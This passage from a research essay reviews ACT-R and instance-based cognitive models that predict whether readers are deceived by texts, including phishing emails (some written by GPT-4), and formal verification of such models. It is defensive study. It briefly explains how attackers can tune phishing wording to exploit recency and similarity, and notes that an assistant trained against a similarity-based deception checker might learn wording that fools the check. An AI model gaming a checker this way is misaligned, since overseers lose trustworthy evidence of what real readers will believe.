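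The model also suggests why fast reading can be a sign of poor understanding. In an experiment that Budiu and Anderson published in 2002, people read a story about a women's meeting that ended with either "The women talked noisily" or "The hens clucked noisily". When the last word was unrelated to the story, as "noisily" is here, people read it faster after the metaphor than after the literal version (748 against 826 ms). People also did worse on a follow-up question about the sentence after metaphors. In the model, when readers find no fact to connect a sentence to, they skip the connecting step, which saves time but leaves the sentence isolated from the rest of the story. The retrieval model in the previous section also predicts fast misreadings, but this experiment tested understanding.

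Budiu and Anderson call their model rudimentary as an account of reading whole texts. It can't work out what a pronoun refers to, such as the "it" in the medicine warning, and it can't process relative clauses. They tested it on four-choice practice questions from a college reading test, after simplifying the grammar of the passages, and it answered half of them correctly. Picking the answer most similar to the passage, without any model of reading, was correct only 15 per cent of the time, which is below chance. Budiu and Anderson give no human score for comparison, but few of the ACT-R models in this area have answered comprehension questions.

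### When does the inference happen?

The two accounts differ on when readers draw inferences. Budiu and Anderson predict that people normally draw none during reading, apart from finding the fact that best matches each sentence, because a rule takes at least 50 ms to fire and readers spend only a few hundred milliseconds on each word. Readers can draw further conclusions later if they need them. In Liu and Demberg's model, the search for an explanation begins as soon as the literal reading fails. In the picture game, the two strategies that go beyond the literal reading took about 3.5 and 4 seconds, and a skilled reader covers about 14 words in 3.5 seconds.

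The data on Mary can't settle this, because participants gave their explanations after reading, in answer to a question. Liu and Demberg acknowledge that participants may not have drawn the inference while reading. Perhaps the question "How often do you think Mary usually eats?" made them look for a meaning in David's remark that they would otherwise have missed.

The answer would change what a deployer should test for. If patients draw the inference as they read, many will finish the leaflet believing that the combination is safe at lunch. If they draw it only when something prompts them, the false belief may form at lunch the next day, when a patient tries to remember what the leaflet said about breakfast. The patient would then be drawing the inference from what they remember of the text, which neither model simulates.

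## Can an ACT-R model predict whether a reader will be deceived by an email?

Research on phishing is probably the published use of ACT-R that comes closest to checking a text for deception. A phishing email pretends to come from someone the reader trusts, such as a bank or a colleague, so that the reader will click a link or hand over information. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington have built models that take the words of an email and predict whether a person will trust it. The models predict a decision instead of a reading time, and nobody has to translate the sentences by hand first. GPT-4 wrote some of the emails in one of the experiments.

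The models do this by comparing the new email with emails the person has seen before. They leave out almost everything in the ACT-R models of reading. They don't parse sentences, work out what "it" refers to or infer why the writer said something.

### Deciding by recalling similar emails

Instance-based learning is a theory of decision-making that Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere published in 2003. According to the theory, people who face a choice recall similar situations, what they did then and how it turned out. An ACT-R model stores each remembered case, or instance, as a chunk. For an email, the instance might include the sender, subject, body, link and the reader's decision.

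When a new email arrives, every stored instance gets an activation. Malloy, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Training Users Against Human and GPT-4 Generated Social Engineering Attacks*, write it like this:

*A*ᵢ = ln(Σ *t*^(−*d*)) + *μ* Σ *w*ⱼ(*S*ᵢⱼ − 1) + noise

The first term is the base level, and the second is the penalty ACT-R applies to partial matches. *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of feature *j* in the two emails, from 0 to 1, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that feature. The mismatch penalty *μ* sets how much differences matter overall.

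The probability of recalling each instance follows ACT-R's formula for competing chunks, without the retrieval threshold:

*P*ᵢ = e^(*A*ᵢ/*θ*) / Σ e^(*A*ₖ/*θ*)

The temperature *θ* controls how strongly the most active instance dominates. Modellers often set it to √2 times the noise parameter, which gives 0.354 for a noise of 0.25.

An ordinary ACT-R retrieval returns one chunk. Instance-based models usually blend instead, which means that they average the outcomes of all the instances, weighted by the probability of recalling each:

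*V* = Σ *P*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the outcome stored with instance *i*. Malloy and colleagues compute a separate *V* for each possible answer from the points people won or lost when they gave that answer before. The simulated reader then picks the answer with the higher *V*, or picks at random with odds that favour it.

Suppose an email asks the reader to confirm the address for a parcel, and the reader remembers two earlier emails. One step ago there was a phishing email about a locked bank account, which has a similarity of 0.4 to the new email. Four steps ago there was a genuine delivery notice, with a similarity of 0.9. With a decay of 0.5, a mismatch penalty of 1, a single feature and no noise, the activations are:

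- phishing email: ln(1^(−0.5)) + (0.4 − 1) = −0.60
- genuine notice: ln(4^(−0.5)) + (0.9 − 1) = −0.79

The reader recalls the phishing email with probability 0.63 at a temperature of 0.354, because it is more recent than the genuine notice, although the notice more closely matches the email being judged. If phishing counts as 1 and safe as 0, the blended value is also 0.63, so the reader rejects the email being judged.

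If the attacker copies the wording of the genuine notice, the notice's similarity to the new email rises to 1.0 and that of the bank phishing email falls to 0.1. Their activations are then −0.69 and −0.90, respectively. The reader now has a 0.64 probability of recalling the genuine notice and trusting the new email.

### How earlier emails can set a reader up

Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Cognitive Dynamics in End-User Response to Phishing Emails*, built such a model in ACT-R and illustrated it with an invented employee called Alice. She likes dogs. Her memory holds five emails from strangers, whose links she ignored, and five work emails from colleagues, whose links she clicked. Three new emails arrive:

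1. A stranger writes about dogs. Alice clicks in less than 1 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs.
2. A trusted colleague writes and mentions dogs. She clicks in 98.8 per cent.
3. An attacker who has watched her behaviour poses as a colleague and writes about dogs. She clicks in 56.6 per cent.

The third email resembles the strangers' emails more than the colleagues', but it also resembles the second email, which Alice clicked on a moment ago. Each click also becomes a new instance, which makes the next click more likely.

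The same AI-written message can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another because of what each has read before. A checker that looks at an assistant's replies one at a time would miss harm that builds up over several replies.

Cranford and colleagues then tested the model on data Rajivan and Gonzalez published in 2018. In that experiment, 340 people handled the inbox of a fictional office manager, which held 20 emails, half of them phishing. The model received each participant's first ten emails and decisions as memories and predicted the next ten decisions. It correctly predicted 63.4 per cent of the decisions about phishing emails and 58.6 per cent of those about benign ones.

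Those figures are only slightly better than guessing. Participants responded to about 40 per cent of the phishing emails and 48 per cent of the benign ones, so always predicting no response would have been right about 60 per cent of the time for phishing emails and 52 per cent for benign ones.

Cranford and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the model measured similarity. The model used a tool that combines latent semantic analysis with WordNet, a database of word meanings, to score the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. The tool rates "happy dog" and "joyful puppy" at 0.65, for example, and "happy dog" and "hot tea" at 0. But its scores for whole emails hardly distinguished phishing from benign ones. The phishing emails had an average similarity of 0.36 to each other and 0.39 to the benign emails.

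### A better fit, and a test on a second study

In *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience* (2021), Cranford, Singh and colleagues applied an improved version of the model to a training experiment with 298 people. Participants judged 10 emails, then 40 with feedback, then another 10. Depending on the group, 10, 20 or 30 of the 40 training emails were phishing. People who saw more phishing emails in training identified more of them afterwards, but also rejected more genuine emails.

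The model reproduced this pattern closely, although it reacted to the share of phishing emails somewhat more strongly than people did. It did so after Cranford and colleagues had changed three settings, which have a large effect on the parcel example:

| Setting | 2019 model | 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
| Decay *d* | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mismatch penalty *μ* | 1 | 2 |
| Temperature *θ* | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Chance of recalling the phishing email in the first parcel example | 0.55 | 0.06 |

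(The last row is calculated from the equations above.)

The reasons for the changes are sensible. With the default decay, the simulated reader gave too much weight to the last few emails and classified too many as safe. Cranford and colleagues argue that people come to the experiment with memories of years of emails, and that these memories no longer fade noticeably. The higher penalty and lower temperature compensate for a similarity tool that gives most pairs of emails middling scores.

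But with a decay of 0, it no longer matters when a reader saw an email. That removes the recency effect that helped the attacker deceive Alice. The medicine patient's memory of the warning would also never fade, so we can't simply reuse settings that suit a phishing experiment for a leaflet.

Cranford and colleagues also had to adjust the model's starting memories. Most people receive far more genuine emails than phishing emails, but a model that started with a realistic mix classified too many emails as safe, so they gave it five of each kind. They suggest that phishing emails may be more memorable because they are more emotional, or that participants expected to find some. If the second explanation is right, the equal mix reflects how suspicious people are in a phishing experiment, and the model will underestimate how easily an email deceives them at work.

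To test whether the model generalised, Cranford and colleagues ran it on an experiment by Hakim and colleagues that had different participants, emails and instructions. In that experiment, 97 people rated 160 emails from 1 ("definitely safe") to 4 ("definitely suspicious"), without feedback. Blending suits ratings because it can average past ratings, weighted by the probability of recalling each one. If a reader recalls a case rated 4 with probability 0.63 and a case rated 1 with probability 0.37, the blended rating is 2.89, which rounds to 3.

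The model's average ratings came close to people's for all four types of email:

- Real benign emails scored about 2.
- Real and simulated phishing emails scored almost 3.
- Simulated benign emails scored about 2.5. The experimenters had made these by toning down simulated phishing emails, and the model found them suspicious because they still resembled the originals.

The spread among simulated readers also matched the spread among people. This is a better test than most ACT-R reading models have faced, because the emails and the participants were both new. But the result wasn't purely a prediction, because Cranford and colleagues had to add two extra phishing emails to each simulated reader's starting memory to match people's suspicion, and randomly vary the starting memories to match the differences between people. The comparison also used averages over types of email, whereas a deployer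 needs to know whether a particular text will deceive its readers.

### Emails that GPT-4 wrote

Malloy and colleagues began with 360 emails written by human security experts and made three further versions of each. In the first, GPT-4 kept the human text but added a visual design with features such as logos and banners. In the second, GPT-4 rewrote the text and added a design, and the third used GPT-4's text without the design. Each participant saw emails from only one of the four versions and judged 10 before training, 40 with feedback and 10 afterwards. The analysis covers 207 people.

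The hardest emails combined human writing with GPT-4's design. People who trained on them improved by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 10.4 points for people whose emails GPT-4 had both written and designed. No other difference between groups was statistically significant. Training also made people worse at recognising genuine emails in both groups that saw a mixture of human and GPT-4 work.

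The measure is how much people improved with training, which isn't quite the same as how deceptive an email is on first reading. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and Malloy and colleagues suspect that its safety training made its phishing emails less convincing, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can write. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports a more realistic test, in which researchers sent 101 people scam emails, emails by human experts, emails by AI, and emails by AI with human help, and compared how often each type succeeded. None of the reader models in this section has been tested on predicting how people respond to emails outside a sorting task.

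At the end of the GPT-4 study, participants also estimated how many of the emails an AI had written. Those who gave higher estimates had labelled more emails as phishing, especially when GPT-4 had designed the layout, and they did worse on genuine emails. Malloy and colleagues interpret this as a bias against text that people believe to be AI-written. Because the question came at the end, people who had found many emails suspicious could instead have concluded for that reason that an AI had written them.

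If the bias is real, a patient who distrusts AI might dismiss an assistant's correct warning about the blue capsules, and a specification that looks only for misleading text would not catch this. Malloy and colleagues' simulated reader can't show the bias directly either, because its instances record the email, the answer and the points, but not who the reader thinks wrote the email.

### What the training simulation establishes

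Malloy and colleagues wanted to use their model to choose training emails for each learner. The program gives a simulated learner the same history as the real one, searches all the emails for the one the simulated learner is most likely to get wrong, and shows it to the real learner next. In the simulation, learners who trained on these emails improved clearly more than learners who saw random ones.

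This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Malloy and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters until its improvement matched that of the human participants. The match therefore doesn't independently support the model. The simulated learners were also the same kind of model as the teacher, so any error in the theory of how people learn would affect both, and the teacher would still look effective.

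Malloy and colleagues planned to run a trial with real learners next. Malloy, Fang and Gonzalez (2026) continued the work on training in *Improving online anti-phishing training using cognitive large language models*.

### What goes into the memory

The equations of instance-based learning are short, and researchers mostly agree on them. Deciding what to put in the slots is harder, because similarity depends on that choice. Modellers have tried three main ways of encoding an email.

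The oldest method is to have people code features by hand. Experts had marked Malloy and colleagues' original emails for attributes, and phishing training typically covers signs such as urgent language or a request for confidential information. Such features are easy to understand, but someone has to code every new email. They may also be the wrong features for an untrained reader. For example, an expert will store the fact that a link leads somewhere other than its text suggests, but a reader who never checks links won't.

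The second way is to use an embedding, a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with related content get similar lists. The similarity of two emails is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Budiu and Anderson's similarity scores came from latent semantic analysis, which produces such lists. GloVe does too, giving each word the same list wherever it appears, whereas BERT, an early neural language model from Google, takes the surrounding words into account. Malloy and colleagues used embeddings from GPT-4. This method works on any text and costs almost nothing.

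The third is to encode what the reader thinks the email is for, such as requesting an action or reminding them of a deadline.

*Modeling Phishing Decision using Instance Based Learning and Natural Language Processing* (Xu, Singh and Rajivan, 2022) compares the second and third approaches, and Xu's thesis, *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* (2023), gives a fuller account. The data come from a game in which some participants played employees with invented life stories and others played attackers, who wrote emails aimed at particular employees. Employees suspected 19 per cent of the emails from attackers who knew a lot about them and 44 per cent of those from attackers who knew little. The number of personal details in an email made no measurable difference. The well-informed attackers did better because they could pose convincingly as a friend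 or colleague.

A measure of topic or wording might easily miss a difference of that sort, and the modelling results are consistent with this. Xu built a model of each of the 84 employees, stored some of that person's emails and decisions in its memory, and had it predict the person's remaining decisions. With embeddings from latent semantic analysis, GloVe or BERT, the predictions were right less than 60 per cent of the time, and the three methods did not differ significantly. Accuracy rose to 79.7 per cent when Xu replaced the embeddings with labels that the employees had ticked for each email, such as "request for action", "meeting" or "deadline".

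Most pairs of emails were similar under the GloVe embeddings but dissimilar under the readers' labels, and the two sets of similarity scores correlated at only 0.10. Raising the mismatch penalty helped the model that used readers' labels but not the one that used embeddings, presumably because a higher penalty only amplifies differences the encoding has already captured.

The 79.7 per cent should be discounted heavily, however, because participants labelled each email while they were deciding what to do with it. One of the labels was "spam or marketing or suspicious", and someone who has just called an email suspicious will probably not reply to it. The model is therefore partly predicting a decision from the reader's own report of it, which isn't available for a text that hasn't been sent.

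Xu therefore trained a version of BERT on readers' labels to predict how similar they would find two emails. This version needs only the text. Xu gives its accuracy as 71.7 per cent in one place, but elsewhere as about 2 points below that of the readers' own labels, or roughly 77 per cent. Adding features such as emotional wording and whether the email named the recipient gave 74.1 per cent.

In *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions*, Mehrabi and Rajivan (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the labels themselves from an embedding. They then tested the model on a separate experiment with 48 different people and 241 emails that were not in the network's training data.

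| What the simulated reader stores | Needs the reader's own answers? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the reader gave (Xu and colleagues; Xu) | Yes | Over 80%; 79.7% |
| BERT trained on readers' labels (Xu) | No | 71.7% or about 77% |
| The same with features of wording and personal details (Xu) | No | 74.1% |
| Labels predicted by a neural network (Mehrabi and Rajivan) | No | 73% on emails from the same experiment, 62% on the new one |
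| Plain embeddings (Xu) | No | Under 60% |

The drop from 73 to 62 per cent is the most useful result in the table for a deployer, who will always have new texts and new readers. Mehrabi and Rajivan attribute the drop to the labels, which came from one experiment about office email and leave out details such as who sent the email. Medicine leaflets would need different labels, which someone would have to collect from readers.

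### How much of the prediction comes from memory

Xu ran a second experiment that bears on whether the ACT-R part of these models contributes much to their predictions. Forty-eight students each sorted 50 emails while a camera tracked their eyes. Xu hoped that people would store the words they looked at, so that encoding only those words would improve the predictions. Doing so made no significant difference. Using the version of BERT trained on labels from the first experiment raised the F1 score on the new data, but only by about 3 points.

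Xu also gave the simulated readers the emails in a random order instead of the order the students saw. This should make the predictions worse if recency matters to these decisions, but average performance hardly changed. Both this result and Cranford and colleagues' decision to set decay to zero suggest that, within a single session, the models gain little from the part of ACT-R that describes forgetting. The rest of the model mostly compares each email with past examples, and that comparison depends on how the emails are encoded.

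In both of Xu's experiments, the model predicted decisions better when people made them quickly, a pattern we would not obviously expect from a general classifier. Xu concludes that instance-based learning describes intuitive decisions, and notes that people who decide this way are more likely to fall for phishing. That would help a checker, which most needs to protect hurried readers. But people may also decide quickly when an email is easy to classify, and any model would predict those decisions more accurately.

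### An opaque part inside a transparent model

Instance-based learning appeals to people who want a model they can inspect. In the parcel example, an auditor can list the stored emails, recompute the activations by hand and see which memory determined the answer. But if the two similarities, 0.4 and 0.9, come from an embedding, the auditor can't explain them, because they are the output of a neural network with no readable reason attached. Changing only those two numbers reversed the reader's answer, so the part of the model that the auditor can't inspect can determine whether it predicts deception.

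Malloy and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper, *Modeling the Training of Human and GPT-4 Social Engineering Attack Recognition* (2025), that embeddings may be hard to use in a model meant to reflect human thinking. An embedding also assigns the same similarity to two texts whoever reads them. *Leveraging a Cognitive Model to Measure Subjective* (2024), also on phishing emails, describes a measure that corrects for this using a person's past judgements, though it still starts from the embedding.

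The problem is more basic for the medicine instruction. "Do not take it with the blue capsules" and "You can take it with the blue capsules" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their embeddings would probably be close together. A simulated patient who decides by similarity could then recall a permission as readily as a prohibition. If a developer trained an assistant to pass such a check, the assistant might learn wording that changes the embedding without changing what a real patient believes.

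One response is to give up on a readable model and train a neural network directly on people's decisions, as *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) did for phishing. Given enough data, its models generally predicted people's decisions better when people had judged correctly than when they had judged wrongly, but a checker for deception needs to be better at predicting the wrong judgments.

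Predicted labels are a more promising compromise. A neural network still produces them, but an auditor can show ten people an email that the network has labelled "request for action" and ask whether they agree, which isn't possible with a single number from an embedding. Mehrabi and Rajivan report that their network gets 87 per cent of labels right, but they count a prediction as right if it comes within 0.3 of the target, and a network might score well by leaving most labels off most emails. An auditor would need a stricter check, run on the kind of text the deployer cares about.

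*Evaluating text representations in cognitive models of human decision making*, a 2025 University of Washington thesis, found that the intent, tone and sentiment inferred from an email predicted people's decisions better than embeddings of the full text or of an AI-written summary. The advantage also held up better for simulated readers whose behaviour was inconsistent or unusual. In a final, exploratory step, ACT-R production rules that act on the inferred intent replace comparison with past emails. An invented example of such a rule is "if the email asks for a password and the sender is a colleague, reply". An auditor could read that rule and check whether people really behave that way.

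## What can be proved about a cognitive model?

When a model consists of explicit rules, a computer can reason about the rules as well as run them. Cranford and colleagues ran their phishing model of Alice 1,000 times and counted how often she clicked. Such runs only sample the model's possible behaviour. If a simulated patient reaches a harmful belief in one run out of 5,000, then 1,000 runs will miss it 82 per cent of the time.

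Model checking covers every possible run of a model. A program starts from the model's initial state and repeatedly works out every state that could come next, until it finds no new ones. This ends only if the model has finitely many states. If the program finds no bad state, it has proved that the model can never reach one. If it finds one, it returns the steps that lead to it, and the modeller can replay them.

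### Why ACT-R needed a formal definition first

A program needs an exact definition of a state and a step to list every state that can follow another. Such a definition is called a formal semantics, and ACT-R did not have one. John Anderson's 2007 book describes the theory in words and leaves open many details that are decided in the ACT-R software. Gall and Frühwirth, computer scientists at Ulm University, argue in *A Refined Operational Semantics for ACT-R* that formal analysis is impossible without a formal semantics.

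Albrecht and Westphal published a formal semantics for ACT-R in 2014, and Gall and Frühwirth later adapted it. In both versions, a state assigns each buffer a chunk and a delay. If the patient has just searched memory for the warning, the retrieval buffer might be assigned the warning chunk with a delay of 0.45 seconds, and no rule can use the chunk until that time has passed. The model moves to a new state when a rule fires or a requested chunk becomes available.

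### A copy-and-paste error in a model of spatial reasoning

*But does it really do that?* (Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues, 2018) used such a definition to check an ACT-R model of people reading statements like "a is to the left of b". In the experiments the model simulates, participants read two statements and then say whether a third contradicts them. According to the theory behind the model, people arrange the objects in a mental row as they read.

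The simulated reader stores this row in pieces. After "a is to the left of b", it stores a chunk with a in position 1 and b in position 2. After "c is to the right of b", it retrieves that chunk, recognises b, and stores a second chunk with b in position 2 and c in position 3. If the third statement is "a is to the left of c", the reader retrieves both chunks, compares positions 1 and 3, and finds no contradiction.

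Ten rules build the row, and they differ only in small details. To check them, Langenfeld and colleagues turned each rule into a logical formula. In simplified form, the rule that places c looks like this, where the subscripts count the model's steps:

(memory.position2₃ = *x* ∧ statement.relation₃ = right ∧ statement.second₃ = *x* ∧ statement.first₃ = *y*) ⇒ (row.position2₄ = *x* ∧ row.position3₄ = *y*)

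If, after step 3, the recalled chunk has some object *x* in position 2 and the new statement puts *y* to the right of *x*, then after step 4 the row has *x* in position 2 and *y* in position 3. The formulas for all the rules at steps 1 to *n* together describe every possible run of *n* steps. Computer scientists call this technique bounded model checking.

The researchers then add a formula that describes the kind of run they are looking for, such as one that gets stuck, and pass everything to a solver, a program that either finds values that make all the formulas true or proves that there are none. Any values it finds describe such a run. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for three defects:

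- **Getting stuck.** The model reaches a point where no rule applies, although it has not yet given an answer. One mistyped variable in a rule's condition can cause this. The solver proved that it cannot happen in the first six steps, which cover the reading of both statements.
- **Wrong contents of memory.** The model finishes reading but has stored a row that doesn't fit the statements. There are 16 possible combinations of the first two statements, and the solver checked each one. For 15 it proved that the stored row is always right. For the remaining one it found a run that stores a wrong row.
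- **Impossible timing.** The model can't finish processing the second statement before the third appears, whatever its decay rate and retrieval threshold. To test this, the researchers described a run that does finish in time, and the solver found values of the two settings that allow one. When they set the starting activation too low, it proved that no such values exist.

The wrong memory came from a rule that put the wrong variable into position 2, "probably a nasty copy-and-paste error". Nobody had noticed it while building the model. An error like this could go unnoticed in any reader model because it doesn't stop the program. The simulated reader still answers and is sometimes wrong, as people are, so a researcher might mistake a typing error for a finding about human reasoning.

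Someone who ran the model on all 16 combinations and looked at its memory each time would probably have found the same error. But the solver took a fraction of a second, and it would still work if there were far too many cases to inspect.

The timing check is less convincing. To keep the formulas simple, Langenfeld and colleagues made activation fall linearly over time, as ln 2 − ln(1 − *d*) − *d* · *t*. With a decay of 0.5, a fact the reader met ten seconds ago has an activation of −3.6, while ACT-R's own equation gives −1.15 for a single encounter. After a day the two values are about −43,200 and −5.7, so nobody could use this shortcut to check whether a patient remembers a warning overnight.

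The check also tests whether the model can succeed under some plausible settings, because its purpose is to reject models that could never fit the data. For the medicine instruction, a deployer would need to know whether any plausible settings lead the patient to make a mistake, and a solver could search for those too.

### From sixteen cases to a thousand facts

Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019), in *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, moved to a method that represents more of ACT-R. They described it as a network of timed automata, simple machines that have clocks and switch between a few states. Each rule and each fact in memory has its own automaton. When a rule requests a fact, every automaton with a matching fact can supply it, and the model checker explores what happens in each case.

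They translated the spatial-reasoning model, which has about 40 rules, and checked every combination of two statements and a conclusion. The checker stored only 701 states and took 146 milliseconds to prove that the model never gets stuck. They also tested larger models that add two numbers by counting up, recalling one fact such as "8 comes after 7" at each step.

| Model | Size | Time | States |
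|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | About 40 rules, fewer than 10 learned facts | 0.146 s | 701 |
| Counting, with facts in memory | 100 facts, 99 steps | 2.5 s | 2,931 |
| Counting, with facts in memory | 1,000 facts, 999 steps | 254.8 s | 29,931 |
| Counting, with each fact written as a rule | 1,000 rules | 11.9 s | 17,230 |

These are encouraging figures for a laptop, but counting is an easy case because only one fact matches each request, so the number of states grows in proportion to the number of steps. Reading offers more choices. If a leaflet has twenty places where a word could refer to either of two things, it has about a million readings. A checker saves work by merging runs that arrive at the same state, but two patients who understood a sentence differently remember different things, so their runs may never merge.

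Langenfeld and colleagues translated the rules by hand, and a mistake in the translation could hide a mistake in the model. The simulated person always recalls a matching fact if one exists. They left activation and noise to future work.

Two later papers deal mainly with the translation, and neither adds activation. *A framework for the formal operational description of ACT-R* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2020) proposes standard interfaces between the parts of the architecture, so that a program can translate models automatically. *A Formal Operational Model of ACT-R* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2021) gives a new definition of ACT-R in which every module and rule is a separate process. It outlines a proof that the timed automata behave as this definition requires, provided that each automaton checks its conditions and computes its results correctly.

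The work may have stopped there. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funding agency, funded the project from 2016 to 2021, and the University of Freiburg's page on Vincent Langenfeld lists a 2023 dissertation on requirements for technical systems.

### Every memory that fits

A proof about a cognitive model can let memory return any matching fact, instead of using activation to choose one. If the proof covers every fact that memory could return, it doesn't depend on the decay rate, the noise or how often the patient has read each sentence. Gall and Frühwirth also consider all matching chunks in *Translation of Cognitive Models from ACT-R to Constraint Handling Rules*, to find possible conflicts in a model.

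This is a nondeterministic model of a reader, of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for people in general. It also partly answers the commenter who asked Ammann for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The checker's list includes every memory that matches the request exactly, whatever the real activations are.

The list leaves out two kinds of mistake. The simulated patient has perfect memory, so it never forgets a warning it has stored. And because a fact must match the request exactly, the check excludes any reader who takes Moses for Noah, or who links "herself" to a noun that fits only some of the cues. Langenfeld and colleagues say that a small change to the automata would add occasional forgetting, and a modeller could also loosen the matching. Either change would make the set of readers more realistic but make it harder to prove that any text is safe.

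### When the order of the rules should not matter

*A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) gives a test for a different property, confluence. A model is confluent if the same input always leads to the same result, whichever applicable rule fires first. More exactly, whenever one state can lead to two different states, some state must be reachable from both.

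Their test uses a translation of ACT-R into Constraint Handling Rules, a logic-based programming language. The translation allows the same runs as the ACT-R model, so a result about one holds for the other. The test takes each pair of rules, constructs the smallest situation in which both apply, fires each rule separately and checks whether the two outcomes can lead to the same state. The number of pairs is finite, so the test always gives an answer for models whose runs all end. It also covers every possible starting state, whereas the timed-automata check covers only those the modeller supplies.

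A modeller wouldn't want every part of a patient model to be confluent. A patient may have competing habits of checking the leaflet and just swallowing the tablet, and the model should allow both outcomes. Gall and Frühwirth acknowledge in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* that the human mind is probably not confluent, but point out that some sequences of rules should run without interference. The rules that turn a sentence into a stored warning are an example. If a confluence test finds that another rule can interrupt them and change what the patient stores, the modeller has either discovered a way to misread the sentence or made a mistake in the model.

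Gall's *Analysis of Cognitive Models in Constraint Handling Rules* extends confluence analysis to results that are equivalent without being identical. One could then treat all patients who reject the combination as equivalent, whatever else they remember. But confluence doesn't show that the result is right, since a model in which every patient wrongly concludes that the capsules are allowed would also pass the test.

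### Probabilities, and a driver who crashes half the time

Checking a specification such as "at most one patient in a thousand" requires probabilities. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) computes them for an existing ACT-R model of highway driving. The study has all three parts of guaranteed-safe AI. The world model is the model of the driver and the car, the specification limits the probability of a crash, and the verifier is a program called PRISM, which computes that probability.

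They first had to make the model finite. A car's position, speed, heading and controls vary continuously, and dividing the road into a fine grid produces too many states. They kept only the position along the road, the speed, the lane, the acceleration and the time, and treated a whole lane change as one step. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them. The probability that the driver changes lane to overtake is e^(−*αh*), where *h* is the time gap to the car in front and *α* is a constant. They also added noise to the driver's estimate of the distance.

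In one scenario, the driver travels at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15. PRISM calculated the probability of a crash as 0.489. The researchers then added an assistance system that can suggest changing lane, staying in lane or slowing down, and can slightly correct the steering and acceleration. A number between 0 and 1 sets how often the driver follows the suggestions. PRISM searched for the system's best action in every state, and the crash probability fell to 0.242. Crashes also became less likely across 100 randomly chosen scenarios.

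PRISM correctly calculated the crash probability of 0.489 for the Markov chain, but that figure can't be right for people, because drivers catch up with slower cars every day and nowhere near half of them crash. Eiras and colleagues attribute the high figure to human limits such as memory decay and distraction. But the states of their chain contain no memory, and the chance of changing lane comes from a formula, not from ACT-R's retrieval equations. They left the comparison with real driving data to future work. A similar method could choose the wording of a leaflet as this one chooses suggestions for a driver, but it might pick wordings that work in the simulation only because the simulation is wrong.

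A newer approach builds the finite model automatically. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes a program that feeds sequences of inputs to an ACT-R driver model, records the responses, and builds a small automaton that responds in the same way. The program uses random tests to look for differences between the two. Another program treats the automaton as an opponent in a game and searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the driver does.

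This would avoid hand translation but weaken the guarantee. Hajnorouzi and colleagues explain that a finite automaton can't reproduce an ACT-R model exactly, so the strategy is guaranteed to be safe only if the person behaves like the automaton. They plan to run each strategy against the full ACT-R model and refine the automaton when the strategy fails, but their case study did not include that step.

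### Soar copilots

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes earlier proofs about simulated people, including a study of errors by air traffic controllers. It gives the complexity of cognitive models as the main obstacle. One study it covers translated a Soar model of a human and an automated system handling air traffic emergencies together.

The most detailed proofs about Soar concern agents that replace a human copilot. In *Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents* (2018), Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues wrote a 15-rule agent that makes the copilot's callouts during takeoff and responds if an engine fails. They built a program that translates a subset of Soar into timed automata, and used it to check whether the agent meets requirements such as abandoning the takeoff if an engine fails below a certain speed.

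The checker found an error that the flight simulations had missed. When nothing in the agent's situation changes, Soar reaches an impasse. To avoid this, the designers had added a counter that went up by one on each cycle. In the simulator, something always happened before the counter got too large. The checker also covered a flight in which nothing happens for a long time, during which the counter went out of range.

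In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) used a different model checker to run 50 queries on a later copilot, meant for air taxis. Among other errors, they found that the agent ignored the pilot's choice after an aborted landing and could recommend switching to a sensor without checking that it worked. At one point they declared a variable with the wrong type, so properties that should have failed were reported as proved. They noticed because the proofs finished immediately, which might not seem suspicious to someone hoping for a particular result.

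This work is of limited use for modelling readers because the Soar agent plays the machine, and the human pilot appears only as an assumption that the pilot answers every sensor warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the pilot who doesn't answer, and who resembles the patient who doesn't read the leaflet, to future work. Neither copilot used substates or learned new rules. NL-Soar needs both to explain how readers get stuck and form habits, so it can't be checked with the current translators.

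### A theorem about the patient

For the medicine instruction, one could state this theorem:

> Let *M* be the patient model, *w* the instruction, and *I* the set of starting memories a patient might have. For every starting memory in *I*, every run of *M* that reads *w*, waits a day and then answers the question "Can I take the two together?" ends with an answer other than "yes".

A very small version of *M* is enough to show how a checker would treat it. When the patient reads "Do not take it with the blue capsules", memory may return either the tablet or the food as the meaning of "it". The next day, the patient recalls the warning or forgets it. If memory returns nothing, one of two rules fires, and the patient either admits to not knowing or trusts the doctor not to prescribe medicines that clash. This gives five possible runs:

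| Meaning of "it" | What memory returns a day later | Next rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | The warning | Follow the warning | No |
| Tablet | Nothing, because the patient forgot | Admit not knowing | Don't know |
| Tablet | Nothing, because the patient forgot | Trust the doctor | Yes |
| Food | Nothing about the two medicines | Admit not knowing | Don't know |
| Food | Nothing about the two medicines | Trust the doctor | Yes |

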